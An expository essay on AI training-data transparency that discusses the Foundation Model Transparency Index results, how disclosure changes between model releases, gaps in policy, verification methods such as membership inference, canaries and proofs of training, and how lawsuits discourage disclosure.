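Developers can publish more than the law requires. Since 2023, researchers based mainly at Stanford have used the Foundation Model Transparency Index to measure how much developers publish. (A foundation model is a large model, such as a language model, that people adapt to many uses.) The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. No later edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

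### How the index scores data

A company can earn up to 100 points, one for each indicator that its disclosures about its main model satisfy. Twenty of the indicators concern data. Twelve of these cover how the company acquired the data, and three cover how it processed the data. The other five cover the size, languages and subject areas of the resulting data, whether a named outsider has direct access to it, and whether outsiders could assemble the same data.

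For public datasets, licensed data and several other categories, the company must name its five largest sources. It must give the size to one significant figure, so "about 4 trillion tokens" earns the point. It must also give the share of every language that makes up at least 1 percent of the data and explain how it identified the languages.

Seven companies wrote their own reports for the 2025 edition. Wan and colleagues compiled reports on the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their totals by almost 10 points on average.

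If a contract prevents a company from disclosing a fact, the company generally still gets the point for explaining that, so a point does not always mean that the public has learned the fact. The index also partly measures cooperation. On 59 percent of the indicators for data and computing resources, only companies that had written their own reports earned points.

### The results for data

| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
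|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

Without IBM, the averages would fall to 25 percent for acquisition and 8 percent for properties. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed none of the five properties, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed only the size of their data. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although journalists have reported many licensing deals.

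The average total score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index's 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Much of that may be due to changes in the index, since 55 of the indicators were new and the list of companies had changed. AI21 Labs is clearer evidence of a decline, because it disclosed a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024 but gave no size in 2025. The summary page from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), also reports that 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74 percent the year before.

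Anthropic said it withheld information for 27 of the 100 indicators because the information is proprietary. Google warned that details about training data could help attackers poison it by planting harmful text where a developer will collect it. That is a good reason to withhold which small websites a crawler will visit next, but it hardly explains withholding the share of French in last year's corpus.

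The scores are for models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so they predate the EU's training-content summaries. Wan and colleagues expect the summaries to raise future scores. They will probably raise scores on the crawler indicator, because the EU template asks for a crawler's name and behaviour. But a provider that ticks the template's box for 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens would not earn the index's point for size.

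### Disclosure from one release to the next

Developers often release a new model within months of the last one, and each needs its own documentation. To examine whether developers keep up, Islam and Zaman applied 24 of the index's indicators to 41 releases from 17 model families, counting only what developers had disclosed about pretraining. Fifteen of the indicators concern data, and the rest cover computing, training methods, earlier models and train-test overlap.

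The 41 releases scored an average of 8.90 out of 24, with a median of 6 and a range of 1 to 18. Developers stated how much data they had used much more often than what it consisted of. Of the 41 releases, 37 earned the point for size, nine for naming the main public datasets, three for the mix of subject areas and two for the mix of languages.

| Family | Scores in order of release |
|---|---|
| Llama | 10, 6, 8 |
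| Falcon | 10, 4, 7, 6 |
| Gemma | 5, 5, 4 |
| Qwen | 5, 3, 3, 5 |
| Phi | 5, 9, 7, 3 |
| DeepSeek | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Mistral | 1, 1, 3 |
| OLMo | 15, 17, 17 |
| K2 | 17, 15 |
| Marin | 16, 16 |

These ten families allow 24 comparisons between consecutive releases. The score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed level in seven. In total, later releases lost 38 points that their predecessors had earned and gained 28 new ones. Only Mistral and OLMo scored higher in their last release than in their first.

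A total score can stay the same while its components change. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, but Olmo 3 gained points on crawling, subject mix and hardware, and lost points on the amount of computing used, who supplied it, and whether the model derives from an earlier one.

Meta's Llama models are the most instructive case for data.

| Release | What Meta disclosed about the sources | Acquisition (out of 7) | Processing (out of 3) |
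|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | Web text from Common Crawl (67%) and C4 (15%); GitHub, Wikipedia and books (4.5% each); papers from arXiv (2.5%); questions and answers from Stack Exchange (2%) | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 2 | A new mix of publicly available sources | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | General knowledge 50%, mathematics and reasoning 25%, code 17%, multilingual text 8% | 0 | 3 |

With Llama 3.1, Meta again explained how it had processed its text, but it did not resume naming the sources. A novelist could learn from the Llama 1 report that books made up 4.5 percent of the training mix, but she could not tell from the Llama 3.1 report whether the "general knowledge" category includes any books.

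Islam and Zaman counted earlier documentation only if the later release stated that it still applied, so a developer that changed nothing and did not say so would lose points. They do not claim that developers hid anything. They recommend that every release list which earlier descriptions still hold and which have changed. The list would take perhaps a page, and readers would not have to guess whether a description still applies when the new release doesn't mention it.

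### Limits of the comparison

The 41 releases are a selected sample, limited to models that people can download, so GPT, Claude and Gemini are missing. Nearly all have a technical report, which probably makes them better documented than average. ChatGPT scored the releases first, and then both researchers checked the same records one after the other. An error that looked plausible could have survived both checks, and there is no rate of independent agreement to compare with the index's 89.4 percent.

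The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the data. The all-or-nothing rules also produce some surprising scores of zero. Olmo 3 did not earn the point for outside access even though anyone can download its training data, apparently because the rule requires the developer to name an outsider who has it. BLOOM got no point for languages, although its developers published the amount of text in each language.

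Open projects score higher partly because of how the measure is built. The 14 open projects in the sample, whose developers released training code along with their data or enough information to rebuild it, averaged 16.07 points. The other 27, whose developers released little more than the finished parameters, averaged 5.19. Two indicators, for training code and for data that others can reassemble, overlap with the definition of the open group. All 14 open projects earned both points, and none of the others earned either. Four more indicators concern user data and licensed data, and developers who use neither can earn those points by saying so. These six indicators account for just over half of the gap between the groups.

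The sample may also overstate how common such openness is. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, and none comes with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative requires for AI to count as open source.

### Reporting train-test overlap

None of the 13 companies in the index earned the point for train-test overlap, and neither did any of the 41 releases. To earn it, a developer must report the overlap for every capability test whose results it publishes and explain how it measured it. In its report on Llama 3.1, Meta describes a method based on shared sequences of eight tokens and gives figures for key benchmarks, but it got no point because it left out other benchmarks.

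The partial figures are still useful, since a reader can discount a score on a benchmark with heavy overlap. Islam and Zaman acknowledge this and cite Andy Zhang and colleagues, who argue that developers should publish either their training data or overlap statistics. Zhang and colleagues also give credit for less complete reporting.

When a corpus is private, outsiders depend on the developer to report how much it overlaps with test data. The usual reasons for secrecy are weak here, because an overlap rate reveals almost nothing about whose text is in the corpus or where the developer got it. Disclosing the rate can, however, make a high test score less impressive.

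### Matching disclosure to its purpose

The index counts disclosures but does not assess what each would let someone do. Shen and colleagues, two of whom co-authored the index, distinguish several levels of disclosure and ask which is the lowest that would serve each goal.

| Level | What outsiders get | A goal it could serve |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset information | A description of the content and processing | Choosing a product that avoids personal data |
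| Supply-chain information | A description of collection, licences, vendors and workers' pay | Choosing a product made by fairly paid workers |
| Membership access | A yes or no for any given document | Learning whether one's own text was used |
| Subset access | Samples or parts of the data | Judging whether the data are representative |
| Full access | All the data | Checking any of the other disclosures |

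A policy has what they call a *specification gap* when it demands a lower level than its goal requires. Current laws stop at descriptions.

Suppose Halima, the gardener from the earlier example, wants to know whether a company trained a model on her article about tomato blight. Let *C* be the corpus with her article, *x* the article, and *D* the description that the company publishes. If

*D*(*C*) = *D*(*C* without *x*),

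then she cannot learn the answer from the description, however honest it is. An article of 800 tokens makes up 0.000000008 percent of a corpus of 10 trillion. Removing it would not change the stated size, the share of Swahili, the list of large datasets or the answer about copyright. Even a complete list of websites would tell her only that the company had taken something from her site.

A membership query checks whether a given text is in a dataset, but someone has to decide what counts as a match. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a court allowed owners of texts to inspect training data. Shen and colleagues warn that an inspector in such a case might search only for exact strings and so miss paraphrases, translations and copies with typos. They want researchers to develop tests that give fewer false negatives.

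Some properties of a model cannot be verified from its training corpus, even with full access to the data. An outsider could establish that the corpus underrepresents Jamaican English, but not that the model treats Jamaicans badly, because the developer may have given the few Jamaican texts extra weight in training. A model trained on perfectly balanced data can also still be biased.

### The comparison with food labels

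Advocates of data transparency often cite nutrition labels on food. Shen and colleagues reply that American food labels are a poor example because hardly anyone enforces them. They call the difference between a written rule and its application the *enforcement gap*.

American food labels became widespread after 1973, and several federal agencies now share responsibility for them. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples in 1994, it found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random testing, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Federal law gives competitors, but not consumers, a right to sue. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over a pomegranate drink, and the case reached the Supreme Court.

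An agency that lacks the money and staff to check the labels on juice cartons is unlikely to do better with corpora of trillions of tokens, particularly if, as Shen and colleagues believe, government agencies employ few AI experts. But weak enforcement is not inevitable. Shen and colleagues also note signs of stricter enforcement in Mexico, where the consumer agency has withdrawn thousands of products for faulty labels.

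Food labels are easier to check than a training-data label would be. The FDA could discover the false vitamin figures because a laboratory can analyse a carton of juice without the maker's help, and a competitor can do the same. Nobody can determine what a language model was trained on through a similar analysis, so even a rich and determined agency would struggle to check the label from the model alone. A training-data label is more like a free-range label on eggs, which describes how the hens were kept, so an inspector has to visit the farm to check it.

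Someone who reads a food label is also deciding whether to eat the food, whereas the people with the strongest interest in a corpus may be authors who never use the model and so can't respond to a disclosure by refusing to buy the product.

### Testing a model without seeing its data

A developer can misreport its training data by listing something it did not use or omitting something it did. Outsiders have a few ways to test whether a model has learned from a particular text.

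The simplest test of whether a passage was in a model's training data is extraction. The tester gives the model the start of the passage and checks whether it continues word for word. If the model reproduces a long and unusual passage, that is good evidence that the passage was in the training data, though not proof that the data contained an exact copy. Failure is only weak evidence that the passage was absent, because a model can memorise text without reproducing it on request.

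Membership inference uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each token. For a text of *n* tokens, the tester calculates the average

ℓ(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁).

A model tends to assign higher probabilities to text from its training data than to text it has never seen. But it also assigns high probabilities to strings of clichés, so testing whether an article was in the training data requires a comparison, such as articles that the same author wrote after the model's training ended. The test works poorly when many sources share the same content, as they do on the web. It also requires the probabilities, which a company does not have to reveal.

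An author can prepare for such a test with a canary, a unique string placed in a document before anyone collects it. Suppose Halima generates 1,000 random strings, picks one by lot, puts it on her page and keeps the other 999 secret. Later she checks which of the 1,000 strings a model assigns the highest probability. If the model wasn't trained on her page, the published string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. Shen and colleagues consider this kind of evidence much harder to dispute than membership inference. However, it doesn't work for pages that companies have already collected. A developer's filters may also remove the string, and a model may not learn a string that appears only once in its training data.

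All three methods require the tester to have a text in mind, so omissions are the hardest errors to detect. To confirm that a developer's list of sources is complete, outsiders would have to test everything that isn't on it. If the developer lists 40 sources and conceals another, outsiders can find it only by testing a text from that source. They may think to test a famous novel, but not a private archive they have never heard of.

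Outsiders cannot check other claims by examining the model, such as claims about whether people consented to the use of their data or what the company paid its annotators. Evidence about these usually has to come from those involved, such as the annotators or the firms that supplied the data.

### Inspection and proofs of training

A regulator with access to the corpus could look for omissions by drawing 300 documents at random and tracing each to a source on the developer's list. If all 300 came from listed sources, undeclared sources would probably make up less than 1 percent of the corpus's documents. Finding smaller omissions would require targeted searches, such as for the text of pirated books. The regulator could also check the answers to membership queries, which an author cannot do alone.

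The regulator sees only the files the developer hands over, so a dishonest developer could delete any pirated books first. Reliable inspection therefore needs a way to verify that the files are the full set used to train the model.

Cryptography might let outsiders verify what data a developer used to train a model. Before training, the developer would publish a commitment to the corpus, such as a hash computed from all of it. During training, it would produce a mathematical proof that every adjustment to the model's parameters used only data from that corpus. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the data, and a regulator could check that the files it receives match the hash. Without the proof, a matching hash would show that the files have not changed, but it would not show that the developer trained the model on them and nothing else.

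Developers could also train inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer's hardware. The hardware would certify which program it was running before the developer gave it the data, so outsiders could rely on the certificate instead of a long proof.

Shen and colleagues present both ideas as research directions. The computation has to become much more efficient before anyone can apply it to a large model. Congyu Fang and colleagues also reported in 2023 that an early scheme called proof-of-learning was easier to cheat than people had thought. Hashes match only when files are identical, so if a developer's software changes one comma in Halima's article, the hash of her copy no longer matches. A proof could therefore show whether a particular file was in the corpus, but not whether her article was there in some form.

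Even so, a proof of this kind would address the omission problem better than any test of the finished model, because it covers everything that went into training. It has to begin before training, so it cannot be used for existing models.

### Whether disclosure changes anything

Accurate disclosures may still have no effect, which Shen and colleagues call the *impact gap*. For a disclosure to work, people have to understand it and have an alternative to the product, and their reaction has to push companies in the intended direction. American home buyers face some 50 disclosure forms, which overwhelm them without stopping predatory lenders. Customers who object to a model's training data may find that every competitor has also trained on as much of the web as it could get.

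Companies can also comply with a disclosure rule in a way that defeats its purpose. After the United States required food makers to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because declaring sesame was less risky than missing a trace of it. A developer could similarly protect itself by declaring that its data may include copyrighted and personal material, whatever it has done to remove such material. Readers would learn nothing useful from that statement.

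The index offers some evidence that buyers can influence how much developers disclose. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that these customers demand information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. Amazon's result weakens this explanation, because it is also classed as a business supplier but disclosed little about its data. Shen and colleagues would rely on journalists, academics and non-profits to interpret the details for the general public, as the AI Accountability Lab does when it grades the EU summaries.

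### Lawsuits as a reason for silence

A developer that names its sources may be giving evidence to people who want to sue it. Shen and colleagues argue that a company may therefore rationally prefer to break a transparency rule. AB 2013 would likely be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, which caps civil penalties at $2,500 per violation. By comparison, Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case brought by authors.

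If being candid raised a company's chance of a $1.5 billion loss by just one percentage point, the expected cost would be $15 million, the same as the maximum penalty for 6,000 violations. The EU's fines can be much larger, up to 3 percent of turnover, which for a company with a turnover of $50 billion would also be $1.5 billion. But a company can avoid a fine for publishing nothing by publishing something vague, and the threat of lawsuits gives it a reason to stay vague. The summaries the largest companies have published so far fit this pattern.

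Wan and colleagues agree that copyright cases discourage openness about training data, but they point out that this cannot explain the differences between companies. IBM is subject to the same courts as OpenAI, yet it got full marks for data. IBM may have had less to fear from such cases. It puts the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite model at about $10 million, and a developer of a small model for businesses can more easily do without contested sources than one competing to build the most capable chatbot.

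Lawsuits also force disclosure. The inspection in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* gave the plaintiffs access that neither EU nor California law provides. But few authors can afford to sue, and those who can first need some reason to believe that a company used their work.

Lawmakers could encourage candour by protecting developers from lawsuits over what they disclose, but authors who learned that a developer had used their work could then do nothing about it. In Bovens's terms, they would have information without consequences. Developers would more readily accept confidential disclosure to a regulator. But if the regulator told authors whether a dataset included their work, each confirmation could lead to a lawsuit, and developers would again have a reason to leave things out.
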